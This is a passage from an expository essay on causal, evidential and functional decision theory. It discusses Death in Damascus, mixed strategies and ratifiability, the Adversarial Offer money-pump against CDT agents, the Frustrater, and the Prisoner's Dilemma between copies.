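A traveller who leans towards staying, with x = 0.6, values Aleppo at 5.8 and Damascus at 4.2. This is a reason to lean the other way, though not to leave at once. The traveller lowers x a little and recalculates. The adjustments stop at x = 1/2, where both cities are worth 5.

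The final probability of buying the coin is always zero. An option can keep a positive probability only if no other option is worth more, and the better city is always worth at least Δ more than the coin. Even a traveller who was certain to buy the coin would set p at 1/2, value each city at 5, and prefer to keep the fee.

Isaac Levi objected to the method, arguing that people cannot coherently assign probabilities to options while they are still choosing among them. As Lu replies, the instability doesn't depend on such probabilities, because one can find it just by supposing that one stays and then asking which city looks better.

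Deliberational theorists disagree about what to do once the odds are even. On Lu's account, Joyce lets the traveller pick either city for no reason, while William Harper permits only the even mixture. Joyce's traveller is in an awkward position, because knowing their pick would give them a reason to go to the other city. But neither view gives the traveller a reason to pay the merchant. Deliberation corrects a traveller who confidently heads for one city, but it doesn't help one who is evenly torn when Death has already predicted where they will go.

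### Mixed acts as options

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. The even mixture guarantees the traveller an average of 5. Any other mixture lets Death lower that average. If he knows that the traveller will stay with probability 0.6, for example, he can wait in Damascus and hold the average down to 4. Harper's rule is to choose, from the ratifiable options, mixtures included, the one with the highest expected value by CDT's standard. A traveller who has settled at even odds does not need a coin, because he will have "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device".

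An example that Harper borrows from Skyrms shows how much mixtures can matter. A very good predictor puts money under three shells, and the player may take what is under one of them:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Without mixtures, only shell 1 is ratifiable, and it pays ten cents. A player who is sure of taking shell 2 expects more from shell 3, and one who is sure of taking shell 3 expects more from shell 2. With mixtures, the player can take shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. If the predictor chooses with the same odds but can't foresee which shell the player will draw, each of the two shells has an expected payoff of about $73 and the mixture is ratifiable. If she can foresee the draw, the player averages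 about $13.

Mixtures are not always ratifiable. In slides about a related problem of Andy Egan's, Joyce (2009) points out that making a mixed act available need not change the probabilities of the states. If it doesn't, the mixture's value lies between those of the two pure acts, so the better pure act is preferable. In Damascus the even mixture is ratifiable because a traveller who knows they are mixing evenly also thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Joyce also worries that somebody may penalise randomising, and that people can back out after seeing what the device selects. Backing out is less tempting here than in Newcomb's problem, because a traveller with p = 1/2 gains nothing by switching cities.

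Harper makes a small mistake. Suppose the traveller's mother lives in Damascus, which makes staying there worth an extra 0.5 wherever Death is. EDT now recommends staying, and Reed Richter argued that this shows EDT is superior, since both cities remain unstable under CDT. Harper answers that deliberation still settles at 1/2 and that the even mixture is still the safest. Harper is right that the even mixture is the safest, since it averages 5.25 wherever Death is. But if Death is a nearly perfect predictor and x is the probability that the traveller stays, staying is worth 10.5 − 10x and leaving is worth 10x, so deliberation settles at 0.525. Deliberation and game theory thus recommend slightly different mixtures. If Death knew that x was 0.525, he could wait in Damascus and reduce the traveller's average to about 5.01.

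Harper explicitly assumes that Death can predict which mixture the traveller adopts but not the outcome of any chance device, inside the traveller's head or outside it. On that assumption, it is correct to refuse to pay the merchant's fee for the coin, and CDT gives the best advice available. In Ahmed's case, Death can predict the outcome of a device inside the traveller's head, so Harper's argument doesn't apply to it.

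### When Death foresees the tie-break

Schwarz argues that if Death can foresee how the traveller will break the tie, CDT does not recommend indecision after all. In Skyrms's models, an agent compares the value of each option with the value of its present indecision, which is usually the average of the options, but not if being undecided has bad consequences. If Death is 90 percent accurate, being evenly torn is worth 1, going straight to Aleppo or straight to Damascus is worth 5, and buying the coin is worth 5 − Δ. The traveller therefore has a reason to move from indecision towards any of the three options.

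No decision the traveller can make is stable. Once the traveller decides on a city, the other city looks better, and deciding on the coin makes both cities look better by Δ. Schwarz finds this awkward and suggests that CDT may recommend nothing here, or that it needs another rule for ranking the unstable states. If the rule ranks them by how good it is to be in them, buying the coin comes first.

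This is the only version of CDT discussed here that recommends paying the merchant, and it relies on EDT's reasoning to do so. It evaluates the state of having decided on Aleppo by supposing that the traveller has made that decision and adjusting the probability of meeting Death there to match. EDT evaluates every option this way.

Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition in favour of paying by supposing that the traveller must give up both arms to use the coin. Somebody confident of giving them up would expect Death's location to be independent of their own choice of city, and could have the same even chance of survival by going straight to Aleppo with both arms. The example is less persuasive than it sounds, because many people would accept an amputation that raised their chance of survival from 10 percent to 50 percent. On Ahmed's assumptions this one does, since Death usually finds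 travellers who go straight to Aleppo without using the coin.

### Whether anyone could predict that well

Lu's main objection is that nobody has explained how Death predicts the traveller's choice. Lu considers two explanations. Death might fit statistical models to the traveller's past behaviour, but the traveller has never met Death before, and a habit of visiting Aleppo on Mondays is weak evidence of what they will do after such a meeting. Or Death might simulate the traveller's deliberation. Lu argues that the simulation would arrive at even odds but could not predict the final choice, because from there the choice looks random even to the traveller.

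The argument about simulation has a gap. The choice looks random to the traveller because they can't see what breaks the tie. A simulation of the traveller's whole brain, not just their reasoning, would include whatever breaks it.

Neal reaches a more careful conclusion from another of Ahmed's inventions, called Newcomb insurance. The predictor puts $100 in the opaque box if she expects one-boxing and nothing if she expects two-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the player must bet on the predictor. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her accuracy has to be above 75 percent, so that betting on her is the better bet. The totals for each plan are:

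| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that bets on the predictor is $50 worse in both columns than one of the plans that bet against her. A CDT agent who compares whole plans therefore keeps only the two that bet against her, and it cannot settle between them. If it is about to take both boxes, it thinks she probably foresaw this, and a sure $75 looks better than a likely loss of $25. If it is about to take one box, the $175 looks likely. (EDT takes one box and bets on the predictor, which averages $85 if she is right 80 percent of the time. Ahmed's purpose was to show that a CDT agent who decides one stage at a time also ends up with a plan of which one can say "You could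 have done better".)

Since the agent has to act eventually, Neal imagines a display that shows "1" or "2", a button that switches it, and a clock that stops at a moment the player cannot anticipate. The player's choice is whichever number is showing when the clock stops. While the display shows "1", the player grows more confident of having been predicted to take one box, and soon prefers two. After the switch, the reverse happens. The display shows each number about half the time, though with $40 in the transparent box and a predictor who is right 80 percent of the time, it would show "1" about a sixth of the time. The player never decided to randomise, but the choice is effectively random. Neal concludes that forbidding players to randomise in this problem amounts to forbidding them to reason by CDT.

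The player's switching also causes trouble for the predictor. At the balance point, the player thinks the predictor was equally likely to have predicted either choice. If the switching is unpredictable, the predictor is right only half the time, but the problem requires her to be right more than three-quarters of the time. To do better, she would have to simulate the whole person, because a distracting thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair can change when the player presses the button.

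The same reasoning applies to Death. He is right half the time about someone who deliberates to even odds and then breaks the tie unpredictably. He might still be right about 90 percent of travellers in general, since many people act on habit or panic, but this traveller could infer nothing about their own case from that figure. Ahmed's problem therefore requires a Death who foresees tie-breaks and probably simulates people in detail, so that part of Lu's complaint is defensible.

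CDT still refuses the merchant's coin if Death predicts by simulating people, though simulation helps CDT in other problems. In Newcomb's problem, a player who may be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. Neal finds that simulation also settles Newcomb insurance, where a CDT agent does best by taking one box and betting on the predictor, without randomising, for an expected payoff close to $125. For the merchant's offer, suppose the traveller is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares only about what happens to the real one. Let d be the probability that the other copy's choice leads to Damascus. In either role, going to Aleppo saves the real traveller with probability d, and going to Damascus does so with probability 1 − d. At least one city is therefore as good as a coin toss or better, even before counting the Δ that the toss costs if the traveller is real.

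### Reasons to pay

Lu also argues for refusing the coin by analogy with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper saves 99 percent of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot at the last instant but leaves a small scar. The kicker should use it against this goalkeeper. A second goalkeeper is equally successful, but he guesses when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget doesn't help against this second goalkeeper and still leaves a scar, and that Death is like him.

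The comparison does show that randomising can't disrupt a prediction already made. But if the second goalkeeper stops 99 percent of unaided kicks and can't foresee what the gadget will do, kickers who use it score half the time and the others score once in a hundred kicks. This leaves the original question of whether that difference is a reason to use the gadget.

An FDT agent would pay for the coin. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) that Ahmed's example exposes a gap in CDT, because the hypotheses a CDT agent considers about what does and does not depend causally on its act are "systematically impoverished". When an FDT agent imagines choosing Aleppo, it also imagines a 90 percent probability that Death's book names Aleppo, so it values the trip at 1. It values the coin at 5 − Δ, so like an EDT agent it will pay any price under 4. If it had a free draw that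 Death could not foresee, it would use that instead.

This gives a reason to pay only if Death's prediction depends on the traveller's decision procedure. Neal doubts that FDT would recommend one-boxing against a predictor who only sorts people into statistical categories, because such a predictor has no model of the player's reasoning. The same doubt applies to a Death who works from statistics. However, Neal's argument also suggests that such a Death could not be 90 percent accurate about a traveller whose deliberation ends at even odds.

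One can argue for buying the coin without assuming FDT or EDT. Two-boxers who end up poor are usually excused on the grounds that they had worse options than one-boxers, because their opaque box was already empty. Lu defends CDT agents who can't play a mixed strategy in the same way, conceding that they will do badly but blaming the situation Death has put them in. But every traveller is in the same situation, with one fatal city, one safe city, a coin at the same price, and no knowledge of which city is which. Those who buy the coin survive five times as often as those who don't. A CDT agent can still say, correctly, that whatever it believed, some city was worth at least 5 by its own calculation. But it could never collect that 5, because Death had foreseen which city it would pick.

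## The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which a CDT agent could decline to buy at no cost but instead makes a purchase that loses money on average. Two-boxers and travellers in Damascus can blame their losses on the situation they were put in, but this agent can't, because it was free to decline.

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes therefore contain money. Buyer and seller both know these rules, and both know that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no randomiser whose outcome she can't foresee. His payoffs in dollars,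 after paying for the box, are:

| | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy B2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong. Its contents are worth 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, on average, so he loses an average of $0.25. EDT and FDT both recommend declining.

A CDT buyer uses the same probabilities for every option. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1 and B2. Then:

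- B1 is worth 3(1 − p1) − 1, or 2 − 3p1
- B2 is worth 3(1 − p2) − 1, or 2 − 3p2

Since p1 and p2 cannot both be above 1/2, at least one box has an expected gain of $0.50 or more, and CDT recommends buying it. A buyer who does this a hundred times expects to gain at least $50 but loses about $25. He can regret each purchase before opening the box, because once he knows which box he has chosen, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

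The seller doesn't need to be right three times out of four. If her accuracy is a and the prize is M, a CDT buyer will always buy if M is more than $2, because some box then seems worth more than its price. The seller profits if (1 − a)M is less than $1. As Oesterheld and Conitzer show, some prize meets both conditions whenever a is above 1/2:

| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example | Least that CDT expects from the better box | Seller's average profit |
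|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 60 percent | $2.00 to $2.50 | $2.25 | $0.125 | $0.10 |
| 75 percent | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 90 percent | $2.00 to $10.00 | $5.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |

### Why declining is dominated only by a mixture

The following derivation is original. Declining pays $0 whatever the seller predicted. Neither box dominates declining, because each box loses $1 if the seller predicted that the buyer would take it. But a 50/50 mixture of the boxes pays $0.50 on average if she predicted either box, and $2 if she predicted neither. Declining is therefore strictly dominated by this mixture, and by any other mixture of the two boxes that chooses B1 with probability strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

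This is the same $0.50 as in the CDT calculation. As with the merchant's coin in Damascus, the mixture is the reason no fixed belief could make declining best, even if the buyer cannot play the mixture.

A buyer with a private randomiser should use it. The seller can predict an even draw between the boxes correctly at most half the time, so the buyer gains at least $0.50 on average. EDT and FDT buyers who can choose mixtures would also buy rather than decline. If the seller can predict the draw as well as any other choice, the buyer loses $0.25 on average whether he randomises or picks a box directly, so he should decline. As in the guessing game, the safe option is no longer dominated once the other side can predict the draw.

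The buyer can profit from randomising even if the seller can partly predict the draw. If she predicts it correctly with probability f, the even mixture earns the buyer 2 − 3f dollars on average, which is positive as long as f is below 2/3. At 60 percent accuracy, for example, the buyer still earns an average of $0.20.

The even mixture is the safest choice but not always the most profitable. Suppose the seller knows the buyer's odds and always predicts his most likely action. If he declines with probability 0.34 and buys each box with probability 0.33, she predicts that he will decline and fills both boxes. He then makes $1.32 on average. An agent with quantum dice can exploit the same weakness in Newcomb's problem under the majority rule.

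A CDT buyer who is given a coin may not use it. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the better box, and a buyer who finds the boxes equally good may break ties alphabetically. A seller who knows this can leave B1 empty and keep selling it to him.

### Two ways to punish a coin toss

Nozick had his predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone who randomised. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who does much the same, leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She may be unable to foresee how his coin will land, but the decision to consult a coin could be as predictable as any other. This adds a column to the table:

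| | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 | Predicted neither | Predicted randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Buy B2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Even mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the new column, anyone who buys a box loses $1, so no mixture dominates declining any more. A CDT buyer may now decline, but only if his probability r for the new column is high enough. If r is below 1/3, at least one box is still worth buying, whatever his other beliefs. If r is 0.4 and he thinks the seller is otherwise equally likely to have predicted either box, each box is full with probability 0.3 and buying it has an expected value of −$0.10, so declining is best.

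The expected payoff for a buyer who actually randomises depends on the probability d that the seller recognises this in advance. If she otherwise fills just one box, the even mixture pays 0.50(1 − d) − d on average. This is $0.20 when d is 0.2 but −$0.25 when d is 0.5, and the break-even point is again 1/3. Even a buyer with a coin that nobody can predict may therefore do better to decline, because he can't hide that he would use it.

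Another seller fills the boxes in the usual way and then watches the buyer. If she sees him toss a coin to choose a box, she removes the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that she can detect the brain activity of someone counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Tossing a coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so a CDT buyer avoids it. But if he simply names a box, he faces the original offer, and by the same calculation as before he values one of the boxes at $0.50 or more. He therefore buys it and loses $0.25 on average.

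With this seller, none of the buyer's options dominates declining, yet still no fixed belief makes declining best. This doesn't contradict Pearce's theorem, because with the penalty a mixture no longer earns the average of its actions' payoffs. CDT still compares declining with an option worth at least $0.50, as it did when it refused the paid coin in Damascus, but the buyer has no reliable way to collect the $0.50.

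Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another scheme, for a seller who can predict that a buyer will randomise but can't observe him doing it. She raises the prize as the buyer grows more suspicious that both boxes are empty, so that one box always seems worth more than $1. If he thinks that both are empty with probability 0.9, a prize of $21 is enough. She then has to be right more than 95 percent of the time to profit from a buyer who picks a box without randomising. The scheme doesn't work against a buyer who randomises and knows how often she predicts it. The outcome of his randomising is no evidence about the contents, so his estimate of the boxes' value is correct on average.

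### Paying to avoid the offer

A CDT buyer loses money on the Adversarial Offer only on average, since one purchase in four pays off. Critics of a decision theory often look for a stronger result called a "Dutch book", a set of deals that someone accepts one at a time and that together lose money whatever happens. Charging the buyer a small fee to undo his purchase, which he always regrets, may not work, because a buyer who knows he will be able to undo the purchase may foresee doing so and then won't buy a box in the first place.

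Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale instead. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will accept, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a CDT buyer treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will contain money with probability 0.25. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday and pays $0.20 to avoid this. If he had refused both offers, he would have lost nothing. The plan of paying on Monday is therefore dominated by a pure plan, refusing on both days, whereas declining the boxes is dominated only by a mixture.

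Paying is still sensible for somebody who knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a buyer who followed EDT on Monday would pay too, if he expected to follow CDT the next day. The seller would prefer him to refuse, since she expects to make $0.25 from Tuesday's sale, which is more than the $0.20 he pays to avoid it. His mistake would be the choice he makes on Tuesday. A buyer who knew he would pick a box by tossing a private coin would expect to gain at least $0.50 on Tuesday and would keep his $0.20.

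In a proper Dutch book, the person offering the bets shouldn't know more than the person accepting them, but this seller knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to the seller unopened.

A defender of CDT might also object that a theory can reasonably give different advice at different times. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, and afterwards it recommends two-boxing. Similarly, if both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends committing to one-boxing before the agent looks inside and two-boxing afterwards. But in these cases the advice changes because the agent has either lost the ability to affect the prediction or seen what the boxes contain. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday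 and the buyer learns nothing new. CDT's advice changes only because it evaluates a present act differently from a future one. Oesterheld and Conitzer are cautious about judging theories by sequences of decisions, but the original offer involves only one decision.

### Whether a seller could do this

The best defence of CDT would be that nobody can predict a CDT buyer. This is a demanding claim, since a seller with any accuracy above 1/2 can profit if the prize is set accordingly. People are often predictable even when it costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost, or about 62 percent of the rounds that were not draws. A seller who predicted box choices that accurately could offer a prize of up to about $2.60 and still profit on average.

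If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can run the code and see what it does, however clever its reasoning is. Anyone who replies that buyers this predictable are not really following CDT would then have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. Deliberational CDT doesn't help here, because a program breaks ties by some rule in its code, which the seller can read.

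The case requires that the buyer can't predict his own choice. If he could, he would know which box was probably empty and buy the other one, and the seller's prediction would fail. This limitation is ordinary, since a program generally can't finish simulating itself before it acts, while a seller with a copy of the program can run it to predict the choice.

Someone could instead dismiss the offer as irrelevant, like testing a car underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they have little to say to this, except that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show what is good about CDT. They also point out that Newcomb's predictor gives money away, so perhaps nobody will ever meet one, but the seller in the Adversarial Offer makes a profit. If there were many CDT agents and they could be predicted, people would have a reason to seek them out.

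Defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's problem is rigged against it, since any decision theory does badly in a problem that rewards people for not following it. This objection does not apply to the Adversarial Offer, because the seller rewards nobody for following a particular theory, and a buyer who declines leaves with what he brought.

### Ratifiable choices

Ratificationism requires an agent to choose a ratifiable option, but the original offer has none. A buyer who is sure of taking B1 values it at −$0.25 and B2 at $1.25 or more. A buyer who is sure of declining thinks each box is probably full, and so would rather buy one. With a private randomiser, the 50/50 mixture is the only ratifiable choice, and it makes money. If the seller always adds a cent to B1, a ratificationist can adjust the mixture, whereas an orthodox CDT buyer may treat the cent as a reason to take B1 for certain.

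When the seller leaves both boxes empty for predicted randomisers, every option is unstable again. A buyer who is sure he will randomise expects empty boxes and prefers to decline, but one who is sure he will decline prefers to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a ratificationist replying that a rational agent should be able to randomise without anyone predicting it. They answer that he might as well declare Newcomb-like problems impossible.

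But this trap works only if the seller can detect randomisation directly, rather than by sampling the buyer's decisions. Suppose she runs the buyer's program twice with fresh random numbers. If the two runs agree, she fills the boxes as usual, and if they differ, she leaves both empty. The mixture that declines with probability 0.53 and buys each box with probability just under 0.24 is now ratifiable, because each box is then full with probability 1/3 and its expected contents equal its price. In general, if the seller uses a fixed number of samples, the expected contents of the boxes change smoothly with the buyer's probabilities, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some mixture is ratifiable.

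The ratificationist breaks even against this seller, but he could do better. If he declined with probability 0.8 and bought each box with probability 0.1, each box would be full with probability 0.65 and he would average a gain of $0.19. That mixture isn't ratifiable, because a buyer who knew the boxes were so likely to be full would always want to buy one.

### Choosing a policy in advance

The Dutch book depends on a conflict between Monday's judgement and Tuesday's. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider "policy-CDT", under which the buyer carries out on Tuesday the plan CDT would have chosen on Monday. He can plan to pay the $0.20, buy B1, buy B2 or buy nothing. Buying nothing is better than paying in every column, so he won't pay.

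However, policy-CDT tells him to buy a box. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the plan of buying one of the boxes still seems to be worth at least $0.50. He therefore refuses to pay to opt out, buys a box on Tuesday, and loses $0.25 on average, which is more than the certain $0.20 that an ordinary CDT buyer loses.

The buyer would decline if he chose his policy before Sunday, while it could still affect the prediction. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it is hard to say how early an agent should choose a policy. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have chosen before his first decision, he takes one box only because he had to decide about the peppermint before the predictor examined him. Otherwise he would have taken both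 boxes. It is also unclear what policy-CDT recommends if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs, but neither can choose a policy for both of them.

### Judging by the worst case

Perhaps the buyer should use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. He would then judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set. If the lowest probability of being full is 0.25 for each box, buying either one has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem, the same rule recommends two-boxing, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this as one way to keep the causal argument for two-boxing without losing money to the seller.

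This rule does better than the other repairs. If the buyer can mix privately, the even mixture is worth $0.50 in the worst case, so he chooses it. If the seller may have predicted randomising, his set of distributions should include one on which both boxes are probably empty, so he declines. If the seller watches for coin tosses, tossing a coin loses $1 and buying a box may also lose money, so he declines.

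The difficulty is choosing the set of probabilities. If the buyer considers only probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 that each box is full, B1 is worth $0.20 in the worst case, so he buys a box that loses $0.25 on average. To decline, he has to consider probabilities below 1/3. The obvious reason to include 0.25 is that a box he buys has that probability of being full. But this is the conditional probability that EDT uses, so a causal decision theorist needs some other reason to include it.

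The worst-case rule also has a drawback, because it allows the buyer to refuse both B1 and B2. These are roughly opposite bets, since one pays when the other doesn't, and some philosophers hold that a rational person should always accept at least one of two such bets if the terms are good enough. Being able to refuse both is an advantage when the seller can predict the buyer, but he might also refuse two boxes that a stranger had filled without thinking about him.

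### Risk aversion and the Frustrater

Spencer and Wells present a very similar case in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, and much of the later debate concerns their version. The agent may take either an envelope, which holds $40, or one of two boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater put the $100 in B if he predicted that the agent would take A, and in A if he predicted B. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Taking A or B with equal probability yields $50 on average whatever he predicted, so taking the envelope, like declining the Adversarial Offer, is dominated only by a mixture.

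Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that people like the envelope because it is safe. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the agent squares that chance, for example, a probability of 1/2 counts as only 1/4. Suppose such an agent thinks the Frustrater predicted the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25. Each box is then worth 31.25, less than the envelope, so CDT with this adjustment recommends the envelope. Causal decision theorists can therefore accept risk aversion and take the envelope, or reject risk aversion as irrational and explain away the envelope's appeal.

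Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, but the same method applies to it. If the buyer squares his chances and thinks that each box is full with probability 1/2, a box is worth −1 + 3 × 1/4, or −$0.25, so he declines. A more accurate seller, who is right 80 percent of the time, can still profit from him by raising the prize to $4.50. He must think that at least one of the boxes is full with probability 1/2 or more, so he values that box at −1 + 4.5 × 1/4 or more, which is at least about $0.12, and buys it. The seller makes $0.10 on average.

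Risk aversion also does little to make a deliberating buyer decline in this case. Solomon calculates that his cautious agent, deliberating about a Frustrater who is right 90 percent of the time, settles on the envelope with a probability of about 0.85. With the original $3 prize and a seller who is right 75 percent of the time, the corresponding buyer settles on declining with a probability of only about 0.05, if the seller's errors are evenly divided. As the buyer becomes more confident of declining, he becomes more confident that both boxes are full, and buying a full box would gain him $2 over declining. In the Frustrater, an agent who is confident of taking the envelope expects a box to contain only $10 more than the envelope.

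Jack Spencer devised an opt-out version of the Frustrater, in which the agent can take $35 or face the Frustrater in another room. An ordinary CDT agent takes the $35, although the envelope in the other room holds $40. Solomon answers that a risk-averse agent will take the envelope and so should go in. This works if the agent is certain to take it. Suppose instead that the agent will take it with probability 0.85 and otherwise pick a box. If the Frustrater can't foresee which option the agent will draw, going in is worth about 38.9 by the cautious agent's own standard. If the Frustrater can foresee it 90 percent of the time, going in is worth about 30.1, and the agent should take the $35.

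### Keeping two-boxing while declining

Spencer and Wells want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but reject the usual argument from dominance, and offer a different one. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, show how hard it is to find a theory that recommends both two-boxing and the envelope. In their combined case, the boxes hold more money and the agent has a fourth option, which is to pay $20 for the envelope instead of taking it for free. A predictor who expected the agent to pay added $40 to each container. The payoffs in dollars are:

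| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted free envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Take B | 200 | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Pay for the envelope | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Borchert and Spencer argue that someone who favours both two-boxing and the envelope should take the envelope for free. CDT recommends one of the boxes. EDT recommends paying for the envelope, because people who pay get $60 and people who don't pay get $40, even though taking the envelope for free strictly dominates paying for it. No weighted average of the two theories recommends taking the envelope for free. If EDT has more than half the weight, paying ranks above taking it for free, and otherwise one of the boxes does.

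Newer theories have trouble with this case as well. One, by J. D. Gallow, ranks two options by how each compares with the other for someone who plans to take it. It recommends the envelope in the original Frustrater but a box here. The same method recommends buying a box in the Adversarial Offer. With a perfect predictor, a buyer who plans to take B1 thinks it is $1 worse than declining, while one who plans to decline thinks declining is $2 worse than B1. The theory therefore ranks B1 above declining, and the buyer loses $1.

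Spencer's own theory follows CDT if CDT's recommendation is stable. Otherwise, it leaves out more and more of the recent past until some option is stably best. In the Adversarial Offer, leaving out everything since the prediction would lead the buyer to decline. But in the combined case, the theory recommends paying $20 for an envelope that the agent could have for free. Borchert and Spencer also describe a variant with the same payoffs, in which one predictor fills the envelope and the other fills the boxes. There, Spencer's theory recommends taking the envelope for free.

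Borchert and Spencer consider only agents who can't randomise privately. An agent who could flip a private coin to choose between A and B would average at least $100, which is more than the envelope ever contains, so they would have no reason to want the envelope.

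## The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second player takes the predictor's place. Two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect, and each cares only about their own points. These are one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

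Defecting earns two points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and one point more if the other player defects, so it strictly dominates cooperating and every mixture of the two. In one respect, cooperating is a worse option than declining the Adversarial Offer, because a single action dominates it, whereas only a randomized strategy dominates declining. But two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and only 1 each if both defect.

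Now suppose the players are copies of the same deterministic program, running on two machines and given the same description of the game. They will make the same choice, so neither can get 5 or 0.

### The case for cooperating with a copy

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that ideal reasoners are in the same position as copies, even if they share only their rationality. He called this idea superrationality. He reasoned that if reasoning settles what to do, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same answer, just as everyone who adds correctly gets the same sum. He concluded that "either all rational players will choose D or all rational players will choose C" (quoted in Fourny 2017, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*). Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, so they should cooperate. In any symmetric game, the superrational choice is the strategy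 that is best if every player adopts it.

That strategy could be a mixture. If both players cooperate with probability x and randomise independently, each gets 1 + 3x − x² on average. This average is highest at x = 1, so cooperating with certainty is best here, although in some other games identical agents do best by randomising.

Hofstadter's argument for cooperation has a gap. Its first half shows that rational players will all make the same choice, but they would also do so if the rational choice were to defect. To conclude that cooperating is rational, a player has to compare the payoffs of everyone cooperating and everyone defecting and pick the better one, as though the question were still open. A defender of CDT thinks it is already settled, because defecting dominates cooperating.

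David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is itself a Newcomb problem. Neal illustrates this with Alice and Sue, two embezzlers at the same company. Each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and each can secretly change it to a payment of $1,000 to herself. Alice's payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with Sue's payment as the opaque box and the $1,000 as the transparent one. Lewis regarded each player as a simulation of the other. Even if the simulation is poor, EDT recommends that Alice cooperate as long as two probabilities average more than 0.5005: the probability that Sue cooperates if Alice does, and the probability that Sue defects if Alice does.

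With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, EDT asks for much stronger evidence. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and d the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. Then:

- cooperating is worth 3c
- defecting is worth 5d + (1 − d), or 1 + 4d

If the other player is equally likely to match the agent's choice whether the agent cooperates or defects, EDT recommends cooperating only when that probability is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. An exact copy always makes the same move as the agent, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. FDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, because it treats both moves as outputs of one decision procedure. But cooperating is not ratifiable, because an agent who is sure that both copies will cooperate expects to get 5 by defecting.

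Hofstadter's method works only in symmetric games, where "the same strategy" has an obvious meaning. Fourny extends it to asymmetric ones by assuming that each player correctly predicts the other whatever either of them does. Take this game, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
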